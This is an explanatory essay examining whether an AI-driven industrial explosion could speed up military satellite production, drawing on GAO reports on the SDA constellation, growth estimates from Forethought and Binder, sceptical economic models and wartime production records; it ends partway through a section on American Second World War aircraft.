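# Could an AI-Driven Industrial Explosion Speed Up Military Space Production?

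## What military space production involves and what an industrial explosion means

Armed forces use satellites to communicate, warn of missile launches and track missiles in flight. For most of the space age, the United States bought these satellites a few at a time, but it now also buys them by the dozen for low Earth orbit, the region of space closest to Earth. Military space production is all the work of turning a stated need into a working system, from design, testing and manufacture to launch and the months of adjustment that follow.

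An industrial explosion is a hypothesized period of rapidly compounding growth in physical output, which would begin once automated factories and robots could build more of themselves. It might let a state field a large military constellation in a few years instead of a decade or more. A state that filled an orbit with military satellites that quickly might gain an advantage, because a slower build-up would give rivals time to respond with satellites or anti-satellite weapons of their own. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from a group that studies how advanced AI may change society, argues more generally that if the growth is fast, a nation that leads in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military lead. That argument is about whole economies, and whether it holds for satellites depends on how satellites are made.

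Continuous coverage from low orbit takes many satellites, because each one can watch a small patch of the Earth for only about ten minutes before another must take over. A satellite in geosynchronous orbit, about 22,000 miles up, keeps the same region in view all the time. A large constellation also loses less when an enemy or a fault disables one satellite. The main American example is the Proliferated Warfighter Space Architecture (PWSA), a low-orbit constellation for communications and missile tracking. The Space Development Agency (SDA), a US military agency founded in 2019, buys its satellites in large batches called tranches. The PWSA is to have at least 300 to 500 satellites, according to *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

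### From requirement to working satellite

Military users and the buying agency first set the requirements for what the system must detect or transmit, how fast, and over which parts of the globe. Misreading these requirements is expensive. In February 2023 SDA hired Raytheon to build seven extra tracking satellites, and later that year the company asked to end the contract. GAO reports that Raytheon had understood the need to detect and track missiles, but had not allowed for the software a satellite needs to run by itself when it loses its network connection, or for the wider task of getting data to the ground in near real time.

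Design turns the requirements into drawings, parts lists and code. A satellite consists of a payload, such as an infrared sensor, and a bus, the body that supplies power, propulsion, pointing and control. SDA's contractors start from commercial buses, which saves less time the more they have to change. Engineers grade maturity on a nine-step scale of technology readiness levels. GAO considers satellite technology mature at level 6 or above, where level 6 means a prototype has worked in an environment like the real one. One contractor's flight software was at level 4 when its programme began and had not reached the target of level 6 by the critical design review, the checkpoint at which a design should be settled enough to build.

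Qualification testing shows whether the design can survive launch and space with margin, and acceptance tests then check each unit the factory builds. A program may have to return to design and qualification even after its design reviews. Contractors for Tranche 1, SDA's first operational batch, completed their critical design reviews in 2023, but a key component from a supplier that several of them shared then had to be redesigned and requalified. Two contractors changed suppliers, and one contract needed another design review nearly a year after the original.

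The factory needs tooling, trained staff and parts, and some of the parts are hard to make. An infrared sensor contains a focal plane array, a detector whose wafer must stay flat through a slow and delicate process. Specialist subcontractors supply optical communications terminals, the laser devices satellites use to exchange data with one another, aircraft or the ground. Ordinary parts can also delay production. In a separate programme for missile-warning satellites in medium Earth orbit, the first launch slipped by eight months, and officials blamed integration trouble, long procurement times and parts shortages. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) gives their example of delays in getting printed circuit boards assembled.

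Serial production means building the same satellite repeatedly, and it is the step most like car manufacturing. Ideally, it follows a learning curve, with cost or labour per unit falling by a roughly fixed share each time cumulative production doubles. Military production runs are still short. In Tranche 1, Lockheed Martin and York Space Systems are building 42 satellites each, Northrop Grumman 56 of two kinds and L3Harris 14, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Development Agency Faces Challenges Scaling its Growing Constellation*. The Pentagon's cost-assessment office judged in 2023 that continuous development from tranche to tranche would reset the learning curve, so contractors would not get the full benefit of experience.

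Integration means making components, software, satellites and ground systems work together. In Tranche 1, five sets of contractor-built ground software have to connect to a common system at two operations centres. General Dynamics, which is in charge of connecting them, compared the early results to railway tracks that did not line up.

Before launch, technicians prepare the satellites and fit them to the rocket, and SDA found that this work was itself a bottleneck. The first two Tranche 1 rockets carried 21 satellites each. After launch, operators carry out on-orbit checkout, in which they contact each satellite, test and calibrate it, and move it to its working orbit. SDA initially estimated that checkout and functional testing would take four to six months. The military gets no service from the satellites until this is finished and the ground system works. A 2022 Defense Department risk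 assessment, cited by GAO, likewise noted that launching missile-warning satellites does not by itself deliver the capability.

### Lead time, production rate and the critical path

Lead time is the time from the decision to build something until the first working unit is delivered. Production rate is the number of units finished per year once production is running. If a state orders 2,000 satellites, the first arrives after three years, and one factory then finishes 400 a year, the order takes 3 + 2,000/400 = 8 years. A second factory of the same size would cut this to five and a half years, and ten factories would cut it to three and a half. Adding factories can't bring the total below three years, because there is no proven satellite to copy until then. Halving the lead time with one factory would bring the total to six and a half years.

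Tranche 1 shows the difference between launching satellites quickly and making them quickly. Its first launch slipped by a year, to September 2025, and then 42 satellites went up within about a month. That pace is poor evidence of how quickly satellites can be made, because the builders had had years to finish these.

The critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence, sets the shortest possible schedule and so determines which steps are worth speeding up. In an invented example, a bus takes 12 months, a sensor 20 and the ground software 30. All three proceed in parallel, and joining and testing them takes another 6 months, so the system is ready after 36. Robots that cut the bus work to 3 months would not shorten the schedule. An AI that halved the software work to 15 months would save only 10 months, because the sensor would still take 20. Anyone who claims that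 automation will make production five times faster therefore needs to specify which step they mean and whether it is on the critical path.

Running steps in parallel shortens the planned schedule, but GAO has found that the risk to the schedule grows with the number of parallel paths. For example, if five deliveries each have an independent 90 per cent chance of being on time, the chance that all five are on time is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

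GAO also criticises SDA for keeping no schedule that links all its tranches, contractors and ground systems. Without one, it is hard to identify the whole constellation's critical path. SDA's officials answer that each tranche is an independent programme and that a single master schedule would undermine a structure meant for speed. But the tranches are not fully independent, because according to SDA's own planning documents, full capability needs the tracking satellites of the first three operational tranches, together with the communications satellites and the ground system.

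### A stock that wears out

A state must regularly replace its satellites in low orbit. SDA's have a design life of five years, after which the agency takes them out of orbit. If every satellite lasts *L* years and the state launches *r* a year, the satellites in orbit at any time are those launched in the previous *L* years, which is at most *r* × *L*. Maintaining a constellation of *N* satellites therefore requires at least *N*/*L* new ones every year.

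The example constellation, which illustrates the arithmetic and is not a military requirement, has 2,000 satellites that each last five years. It needs 2,000/5 = 400 replacements a year. If one in twenty new satellites never worked, it would need about 421. If satellites lasted ten years, the original 400 would fall to 200, but the equipment in orbit would be older. A factory that can make only 100 satellites a year can sustain at most 500 with five-year lives.

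This makes a one-off surge less attractive than it looks. If a state built and launched all 2,000 satellites in a single year, they would all expire about five years later. The state would have to either repeat the surge at that point or keep its factories running at a fifth of the surge rate from the start and replace the satellites gradually.

PWSA satellites have a design life of five years, so keeping 300 to 500 in orbit requires 60 to 100 new ones a year. GAO describes the cost of replacing them as a "must-pay" bill. Launching a new tranche every two years would keep an average of two and a half tranches in orbit, but full capability requires three. To close that gap, either the satellites must outlast their design lives or the later tranches must be larger. SDA had not settled the size of those tranches by July 2025.

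### Where US programmes stand now

The speed of American weapons procurement is usually measured using GAO's yearly survey of the most expensive programmes. The July 2026 edition put the average total time from programme start to initial operational capability at just over 12 years. Initial operational capability usually means that some military units have the system in its minimum useful form and can operate and maintain it, not that the full fleet is in service. The 43 programmes that had reached this point took 132 months on average, and the 17 that had not yet reached it expected to take 149. The average excludes six programmes that have fallen behind and not yet set new dates, so GAO seems right to expect it to rise.

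The survey covers submarines, aircraft and missiles as well as satellites, so it is only a rough guide to any one satellite programme. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* repeats the 12-year figure and traces part of the problem to the start of the process, where the Defense Department's traditional rules for setting requirements have made it hard to incorporate user feedback.

SDA is meant to be faster, and it plans to award contracts for a new tranche every two years, though this is the interval between tranches rather than the lead time for each one. The Tranche 1 satellite contracts date from about February 2022, judging by GAO's dates for the ground contract that followed them, and SDA plans to provide operational capability from the tranche's communications satellites in early 2027. That is about five years, for a tranche that began launching a year late. The comparison with GAO's 12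 years is not exact, because GAO counts from the start of the programme rather than from the contract. A constellation in five years would be remarkable compared with the average weapon programme, but it would not be a breakthrough for a tranche of 126 communications satellites, because SDA expects to take roughly that long without an industrial explosion.

### The two explosions

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability once AI does the research that improves AI. It can happen in software, with little new hardware. In an industrial explosion, the feedback is physical, with robots and factories making more robots and factories. No single robot has to copy itself. Forethought finds it more plausible that a whole set of factories would reproduce itself collectively, with each factory making parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

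The natural measure of such growth is the doubling time, which is how long a quantity such as yearly output or the stock of robots takes to double. If satellite output doubled every year, an industry that made 100 satellites this year would make 800 three years from now. Forethought tentatively estimates that the first self-reproducing robots would have a doubling time on the order of a year. That estimate is for robots in general, and satellite output would grow as fast only if the supply of every scarce part and the capacity for every test kept pace.

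Forethought also describes an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers. The workers might wear cameras and microphones, and the AI would use the recordings to advise each of them in real time and to improve how whole factories run. This stage requires better AI but not better robots, so AI could help a satellite maker with design, code and planning well before machines can replace its technicians.

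An intelligence explosion need not immediately cause an industrial one, because physical work is harder to automate than AI research. Data about physical work are expensive to gather, and the work faces real-world frictions that purely virtual tasks avoid. The physical feedback loop is also slower. Millions of copies of a newly trained AI system can run right away, but it would take years to build millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design.

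## How fast an automated industrial economy could grow

Today a second factory is of little use without people to staff it. Estimates of an industrial explosion assume that AI and robots remove this limit, so that growth depends on how quickly factories, machines and power stations can produce more of themselves. Most put the doubling time at roughly one to two years once the economy consists mainly of automated industry. Reaching that point would take several more years, and some economists expect hardly any acceleration.

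### A one-off gain from AI-directed workers

Forethought divides an industrial explosion into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then runs fully autonomous robot factories, and finally controls nanotechnology, very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. Doubling times in the third stage might fall to days or weeks, but the evidence for this is an analogy with animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. A state that wants satellites within a few years would have to rely on the first two stages.

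Directing human workers better would produce a one-time gain in output, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. Forethought estimates this gain at about tenfold. More productive workers might double output, better-run organisations might triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs might double it again. Together these multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds to ten.

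The tripling looks too generous. It comes from comparing the average firm with top firms, which are about three times as productive. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses American plant data to estimate a much smaller gain. A plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than the average plant, but only about a third of the spread between plants is due to things AI could plausibly replace, such as management and worker education. Closing a third of that gap would raise the average plant's output by about a sixth. Using this figure instead of the tripling, the total gain would be between four- and fivefold. That is still large, but it assumes that half of the new manual workforce can be retrained office staff.

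### Two routes to a doubling time of about a year

Once robots replace the workers, growth can compound. Forethought estimates the first doubling time in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control it.

One way is to ask how long manufacturing equipment takes to produce its own value:

doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value added per year

The note's summary table inverts this ratio and the one for the second route, though the worked figures use the correct form. It also gives the totals for American manufacturing in billions of dollars, though they must be in trillions. In 2022 the sector used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value, so the ratio is 5.4/2.6, or about 2.08 years.

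This is a payback time, which would equal the doubling time only if no new machine started work until the whole stock had doubled. If factories reinvest continuously, each new machine helps to build the next, and the stock grows at a continuous rate of 2.6/5.4, or 48 per cent a year. The doubling time is then ln 2/0.48, or about 1.4 years. If 8 per cent of the equipment wore out each year, the rate would fall to 40 per cent and the doubling time would rise to 1.7 years.

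Forethought considers several corrections, though not the one for compounding. Complex factories often take more than a year to build. The calculation also ignores human labour, which is roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, although robots should cost less and could work day and night. Finally, AI management might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. This assumption accounts for most of the reduction from two years to "roughly 1 year or less", but it relies on the same gains from better workers and better-run firms that Binder's plant data cast doubt on.

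The second route is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock might do three times as much work, and one that also matches the best workers might double that, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

Forethought considers this too simple. The price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If robots doubled every year, that part of the robot's cost would rise tenfold, and builders would have to put up factories in weeks instead of a year or two. These problems largely go away at a doubling time of two years, so Forethought raises its estimate to between one and two years. It then lowers the estimate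 to about one year, because AI would replace human design and management work that might make up half the cost of a robot.

Forethought gives this route less weight, and there is another reason to do so. Wages reflect the value of an extra worker when workers are scarce. Once there are millions of robots, an extra robot is worth much less than $240,000 a year, and the machines and buildings it needs are scarce instead.

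The note gives inconsistent estimates of the first doubling time. The main text puts it on the order of a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades". The longer estimate is more consistent with past growth. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was high.

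### Counting what every industry needs

Manufacturing data leave out much of what a factory depends on. A machine tool needs steel, steel needs ore and electricity, and power stations need machinery and concrete. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) covers the whole chain with input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.

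The calculation starts from US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings each industry holds, and how fast they wear out. Binder then replaces the workers with computing and robots. In the longer version of the work, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, which uses 398 sectors, each industry buys computing in proportion to the labour it used to employ, and robot bodies in proportion to its physical labour. A $30,000 robot running nearly all the time does the work of about four full-time employees, and a $425,000 share of a data centre replaces well over a hundred.

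The last step is to find the fastest growth that the whole system can sustain, known as von Neumann's maximum growth rate. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* gives the condition that, at this rate, the output of every good still covers the amount required for the next round of production. For example, suppose an economy makes a single product, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials, wears out 5 cents of equipment, and requires one dollar of installed equipment. If nobody consumes anything, 55 cents remain for new equipment, so the economy grows at a continuous rate of 55 per cent a year and doubles in 0.693/0.55 = 1.26 years.

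With hundreds of products the same sum becomes a matrix equation:

(I − A − D)x = gBx

Here *x* is the output of every industry, *A* is the materials used per dollar of output, *D* is the replacement of worn equipment, *B* is the equipment required, and *I* is the identity matrix. The maximum growth rate is the largest *g* that has a workable *x*, and that *x* gives the mix of industries that can sustain it. This mix has far more machinery, metal and construction than today's economy, and far fewer consumer goods.

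Binder finds that an automated industrial economy would double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If people consumed half the output and reinvested the rest, output would double every 20 months. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. Additional factories today would have nobody to staff them, so the present growth rate is a poor guide to how fast the equipment could multiply.

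Changing the assumed costs of automation affects the estimated doubling time less than one might expect. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* estimates a doubling time of just over two years if robots and computing are both ten times as expensive and plants run as they do now. Doubling the capital that mines require, with average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, gives 1.2 years if plants run at emergency levels, or nine months if they never stop. Tables for other rich countries produce similar rates. This agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it doesn't test the premise that robots can take over every industrial job.

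The tables also cannot show shortages of very specific products. In the discussion below the post, a reader objected that the most advanced computer chips might be hard to double every year. Binder was sceptical, because chips are a small part of the capital required, but he had not looked into it in detail and accepted that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector. The same problem applies to infrared detectors for satellites. They are such a tiny part of the economy that they have almost no influence on its growth rate, but a missile-tracking satellite is useless without one.

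### Getting from today's economy to that rate

The yearly doubling describes an economy already organised for growth. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* estimates how long the reorganisation would take, starting from present-day American industry and assuming full automation has just become possible. An imaginary planner decides which sectors to expand, keeps consumption at today's level and reinvests the rest. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country now makes little of them compared with what rapid growth would require. Electricity and other utilities grow most slowly, because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital to expand. Binder uses them as the best single proxy for the size of the whole economy.

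| Years until utilities output reaches | 2 × today | 4 × today | 8 × today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants run as they do now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Plants run around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

These times assume that new plants start work immediately. With plants running around the clock, half of output reinvested and a half-year construction delay, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. With 30 per cent reinvested and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Reinvesting more than about 70 per cent hardly speeds growth, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster. The number of robots rises from almost none to about 20 million around the fourth year.

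No actual economy has such a planner, and investors might take time to move their money, so the real transition could be slower. It could also be faster if firms built many robots and automated factories before full automation arrived.

A satellite programme could expand before national electricity output doubles, because satellites take up so little of the economy that a government could redirect existing machine tools and power to them. But Binder expects investors at the start of the boom to bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods before automation lowered them. In those first years, an industrial explosion could make a satellite factory harder to build unless the state gave it priority.

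### Learning and delay

Later doublings might take less time because manufacturers learn. If the first unit costs *C*₁, the learning curve gives the cost of unit *x* as

C(x) = C₁ × x^(−b)

Each time cumulative production doubles, unit cost is multiplied by 2^(−*b*). When *b* is 1/3, each doubling cuts the cost by about 21 per cent, and three doublings halve it.

Forethought found no reliable curve showing how robot costs fall as production grows, so it looked at other sectors. Costs halved after the cumulative number of units built had doubled 1 to 2.5 times in hardware industries and 2 to 10 times in energy. In the economy as a whole, they halved after about 3 doublings of cumulative research spending, which is only a rough guide to the effect of factory experience. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same resources produce twice as many and the growth rate doubles. Forethought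 expects this after the robot stock has doubled one to five times.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year and learning halves costs every three doublings. The next three doublings then take about 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months. Six doublings take 3.6 years, compared with six years without learning. If this pattern continued indefinitely, any number of doublings would fit within five years. That is impossible, so learning must eventually run into physical limits or fixed delays.

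Delays matter more as growth speeds up. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* illustrates this with a single-sector economy in which equipment produces *a* times its own value each year, but new equipment needs a time *τ* before it can start work. Growth then settles at the rate *g* that satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

With *a* = 1 and a delay of half a year, the economy doubles in about 12 months. The doubling time falls to about 7 months with *a* = 2 and about 5 months with *a* = 4. Quadrupling the machines' productivity therefore makes growth only about two and a half times as fast, because it doesn't shorten the delay.

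Even so, Binder's central estimate in that work is a doubling time of four to eight months, without new inventions. The gain comes from redesigning production for cheap labour. Firms would need no offices, would choose cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and could return to older methods that used many workers and few machines. A 1947 steel mill needed less capital per ton than a modern one, which becomes an advantage if robots supply the labour. But these redesigned industries have not been built, and some of the data compare goods that have changed a great deal since the 1940s, so the one- to two-year estimates are the safer basis for planning.

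### Software first, and what it can replace

Most people who expect both an intelligence explosion and an industrial explosion think the intelligence explosion will come first, partly because software improves faster than machines. Forethought estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to double.

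The number of AI researchers could also grow much faster than the number of robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, calculate that running a model of fixed ability becomes about ten times more efficient each year, while the computing available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold each year, while the human research workforce grows by at most 4 per cent.

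Whether this turns into an explosion depends on the returns to research. If one generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation achieves only a 1.5-fold gain, progress fades. Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles performance, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider about as likely as not. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency gains, which supply more automated researchers, from capability gains, which raise the limit on what those researchers can do. Growth eventually slows if the returns on either fall too low, and it also slows if essential research tasks still need humans.

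MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that laboratory machines, manual work and trials that must happen in sequence would slow research even if intelligence were abundant. They still expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade, partly because overall progress is an average over many fields. Mathematics and computer science could advance rapidly even if medicine made no progress. In fields that need experiments, more thought could at least improve the theory.

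This reply works less well for a satellite than for technology in general, because rapid progress in mathematics does not make up for a delayed sensor if the sensor is on the critical path. MacAskill and Moorhouse also test a model in which extra researchers become much less useful because experiments have to be done one after another. In that model, multiplying research effort by ten million raises technological growth to about 20 per cent a year. They concede that the case for a century in a decade then "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas also become harder to find.

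Tamay Besiroglu, a founder of the automation company Mechanize, objects to the idea of an intelligence explosion. On the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he compares the term to calling the industrial revolution "a horsepower explosion". The comparison implies that growth in one input, however fast, poorly describes a change that needs many inputs at once. In contrast, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* expects an intelligence explosion and faster technical change, but rejects the growth rates that explosive-growth models predict. One can therefore accept rapid software progress without expecting physical output to double every year.

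Binder's estimate requires enough robots and AI that can do ordinary industrial work, but not superintelligence or new science. So slow experiments are not a reason to doubt his growth rate, although they could still delay a new satellite sensor.

### Economists who expect slower growth

Economists who doubt explosive growth usually argue that machines and human work are complements, meaning that each is of limited use without the other. A standard formula measures this with the elasticity of substitution, which shows how easily one input can replace another. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), output has an upper limit when the elasticity is below one, however much capital the economy adds. For example, let the elasticity be one half and output be

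Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/L + 0.5/K)

where *L* is human labour and *K* is capital. If both equal 1, output is 1. Ten times as much capital raises output to 1.82, and an infinite amount would raise it only to 2.

Jones and Tonetti apply this idea to data on American growth and forecast a slow acceleration. They expect output to be only 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and only 19 per cent higher in 2060. Even when rapidly improving machines perform most tasks, the tasks that people still perform, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links", hold output back.

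Jones and Tonetti's history of growth supports this mechanism. Since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But most growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, came from giving machines new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that private business would have lost 87 per cent of this growth up to 2023 if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. Future growth therefore depends on how quickly machines are given new tasks.

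The forecast is tentative. An early version of the paper warns that its numbers are likely to change, and it describes its reliance on ChatGPT to estimate the rate of automation as the key weak link in its results. But the argument does not depend on the exact percentages. Automating one task after another has long produced steady growth, and AI might simply continue that pattern.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, take a position between this and Binder's. They agree that capital alone cannot sustain growth while people and machines are complements. But once AI can do every essential task, machines become substitutes for people, and the economy can grow by accumulating computers and robots. Growth might then approach 20 to 30 per cent a year, the historical pace of improvement in computing hardware, provided that energy and other hardware do not run short. At those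 rates, output would double every 2.6 to 3.8 years.

Other models allow the limit to move. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), people and machines may be complements at any fixed level of automation, but growing stocks of data and capital extend automation to more tasks, until human labour hardly matters. Output in the model can then become infinite in finite time. No physical economy could do that, but the result shows that complementarity today need not cap growth permanently. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, show that accelerating growth can instead fall below an exponential path if one important input stops expanding with the rest.

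The two camps therefore disagree mainly about automation. Binder acknowledges in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* that the standard forecast of slow growth amounts to a prediction that full automation will not happen. He adds that this prediction may be right, but that it is about technology, not economics. His figures show what would follow from full automation, while Jones and Tonetti's show how little might follow if automation is gradual. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly wrote that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible, but that his analyses reveal very little about how likely it is.

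### Tasks that resist automation

Partial automation could still allow a lot of growth. Binder notes that if humans had to do only one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. If humans had to do one task in four, production could grow only fourfold.

This assumes that people can move to the jobs that remain. A warehouse worker might learn to load a machine in a week, but would need far longer to learn to align a laser terminal. A specialised industry is limited by the number of people who can already do the hard task, plus those it can train in time. One task that is hard to automate could hold up satellite production while the rest of the economy grew twentyfold.

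Physical work may also be harder to automate than office work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, can require far more computation than logic or mathematics. Bara (2025) builds this difference into a growth model in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*. In the paper's numerical example, computing power grows by about 22 per cent a year, and cognitive work becomes fully automatable after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. If some essential physical task can never be automated, human labour keeps a share of income indefinitely.

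Bara's model is useful for its mechanism, but its 92-year figure is not a reliable forecast. He cites world AI computing capacity of about 10²² operations per second, but his example appears to use that number as the total for a whole year. A year at that rate would supply about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. With his other assumptions unchanged, physical work would then become automatable in about six years. His example also has only half a million full-time workers to replace, which makes automation look easier than it would be in a real economy.

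Binder replies that the mechanical problem is largely solved. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated with them too. The machines could do skilled work, but they needed a person to control them. An AI that could do every remote job would also have learned real-time control and spatial reasoning, so Binder expects it could run such machines.

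How much computing this control needs is uncertain. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder assumes about 10¹⁵ operations per second to match a human brain, with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. Bara gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for physical tasks such as handling objects and navigating, so Binder's central figure is at the bottom of that range. Binder concedes that costs a thousand times higher would slow growth considerably, though he expects them to fall quickly. Robots can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but that is weak evidence that they could do delicate aerospace work.

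### Adoption, energy and regulation

Firms often take years to adopt a technology that already works. Binder argues that this lag would delay an industrial explosion but not stop it, and that a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or railways, which needed new infrastructure. Growiec and Prettner are less optimistic, because firms may have to reorganise how they work, and productivity can stagnate or even fall while they do.

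Binder's reply is reasonable for long-run growth, but the same delay could cancel much of the benefit for a state that hopes to field a constellation in a few years instead of a decade. Three years of slow adoption followed by a 4.3-year first doubling would take more than seven years.

Energy supply could also limit growth. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and burning enough coal to replace it would severely damage the climate. Binder finds that solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could replace fossil fuels, but at today's costs the economy would take closer to two years than one to double. That estimate may be optimistic for solar power, because it assumes four hours of battery storage. When a reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* objected that this would not make solar electricity reliable, Binder agreed that more storage was needed and could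 be expensive.

Governments could also slow the process through safety rules, planning laws or limits on robots. Binder accepts that regulation would slow deployment but doubts that it could stop it. If one American state banned robot factories, investors would build them in another, and a country that gave them up would fall behind rivals that kept them. Military competition strengthens this argument, since a government that fears a rival's satellites has a reason to exempt its own factories from the rules.

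A regulatory exemption would not remove every delay, because customers may also wait years for a supplier to start on their turbine or transformer. The fastest estimates in *The AI industrial explosion part 3* assume no regulatory delay and include the time needed to build this equipment, but not the time spent in the queue. A state could move its order to the front, but another customer would then wait longer until the supplier had built more capacity.

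## How fast production has risen under urgent demand

A state that moves its order to the front of a queue gets its equipment sooner, even though the economy's total output doesn't rise. Governments at war have done this with entire industries, and their records show how fast human managers can increase the output of complicated machines. In several cases, output doubled in less than a year. But most of those products had already been designed, and a converted factory could take a year or more to deliver its first finished product.

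### Growth before and after a shock

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) studied how quickly firms could build robots if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They wrote it for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. They found products for which a war had abruptly raised demand and compared yearly growth before and after. They also worked out how long factories take to build and which parts would run out. They assumed that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers would run production, and they mostly set aside robots building more robots. Their figures therefore suggest what an urgent programme could achieve before an industrial explosion begins.

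If output grows by a factor *m* each year, its doubling time is

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln *m*

The growth factors below come from the Epoch study, and the last column applies this formula to them.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 5.6 months |
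| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× | 5.4 months |
| World first-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1× | 1.7× | 16 months |

American fighter output had been doubling about every three years before the shock. Shell production had been flat before it began growing 1.7-fold a year, a rate that doubles output in about 16 months.

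Denain and Rivière conclude that in the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor after the shock was 1.4 to 2.2 times the one before. That range excludes the highest and lowest cases in the table. The ratio for synthetic rubber was 4.65, but production started from almost nothing, and the industry still took four years to build. The ratio for world drone production was only 1.2, although drone makers supplying the war in Ukraine went from artisan workshops to more than two million units a year. Those two facts are hard to reconcile unless the world total includes many drones unrelated to the war.

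These cases may overstate or understate how fast robot production could rise. Demand for a machine that could replace manual workers might be far greater than any demand in the table. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, which a company short of parts cannot do.

### The wait for a factory

Yearly growth factors can hide how long new capacity takes to open. Setting up a factory's production line matters more than constructing the building. Engineers have to install precision equipment, show that it works and develop the process, and workers have to learn to run the line.

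Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a new factory in China would take six to nine months at best, although 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more. Retooling an existing American car plant is much quicker, at six to ten months. Ford, for example, converted its Louisville plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

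These delays reduce the Epoch forecast. If demand for humanoid robots jumped at the end of 2027, the historical growth factors would imply output of 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière consider 5 to 10 million plausible, because parts would be scarce and firms would spend much of 2028 building factories.

Whether the factory delays satellite production depends on whether the design is proven. If engineers need three years to prove a new satellite, builders have time to finish a factory that takes two, provided they know early enough what it will have to make. If the satellite is already proven, the state has to wait for the factory, and converting an existing plant could save more than a year. Converting a car plant would probably take longer than six to ten months, though, because it has no clean rooms or vacuum chambers for testing spacecraft.

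### American aircraft in the Second World War

The American aircraft industry was small in the late 1930s. At the end of 1938, the US Army's air arm had fewer than 500 first-line combat aircraft, according to its official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. The Aerospace Industries Association, the manufacturers' trade body, says a British order for 200 Hudson bombers that year was a record for the prewar industry. It says the industry had too few tested designs, skilled people, factories and tools, and had to create mass production from scratch.

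Expansion depended heavily on machine tools, which cut and shape metal. According to the wartime booklet *Production Goes to War*, a bomber took more than 100,000 hours of work and contained more than 30,000 different parts. Its engines were made of 8,000 pieces of metal, each of which had to go through a machine tool. *Aircraft and Equipment*, part of the air forces' statistical digest, explains that the Army had to forecast its needs far ahead because some items took as long as two years to produce.

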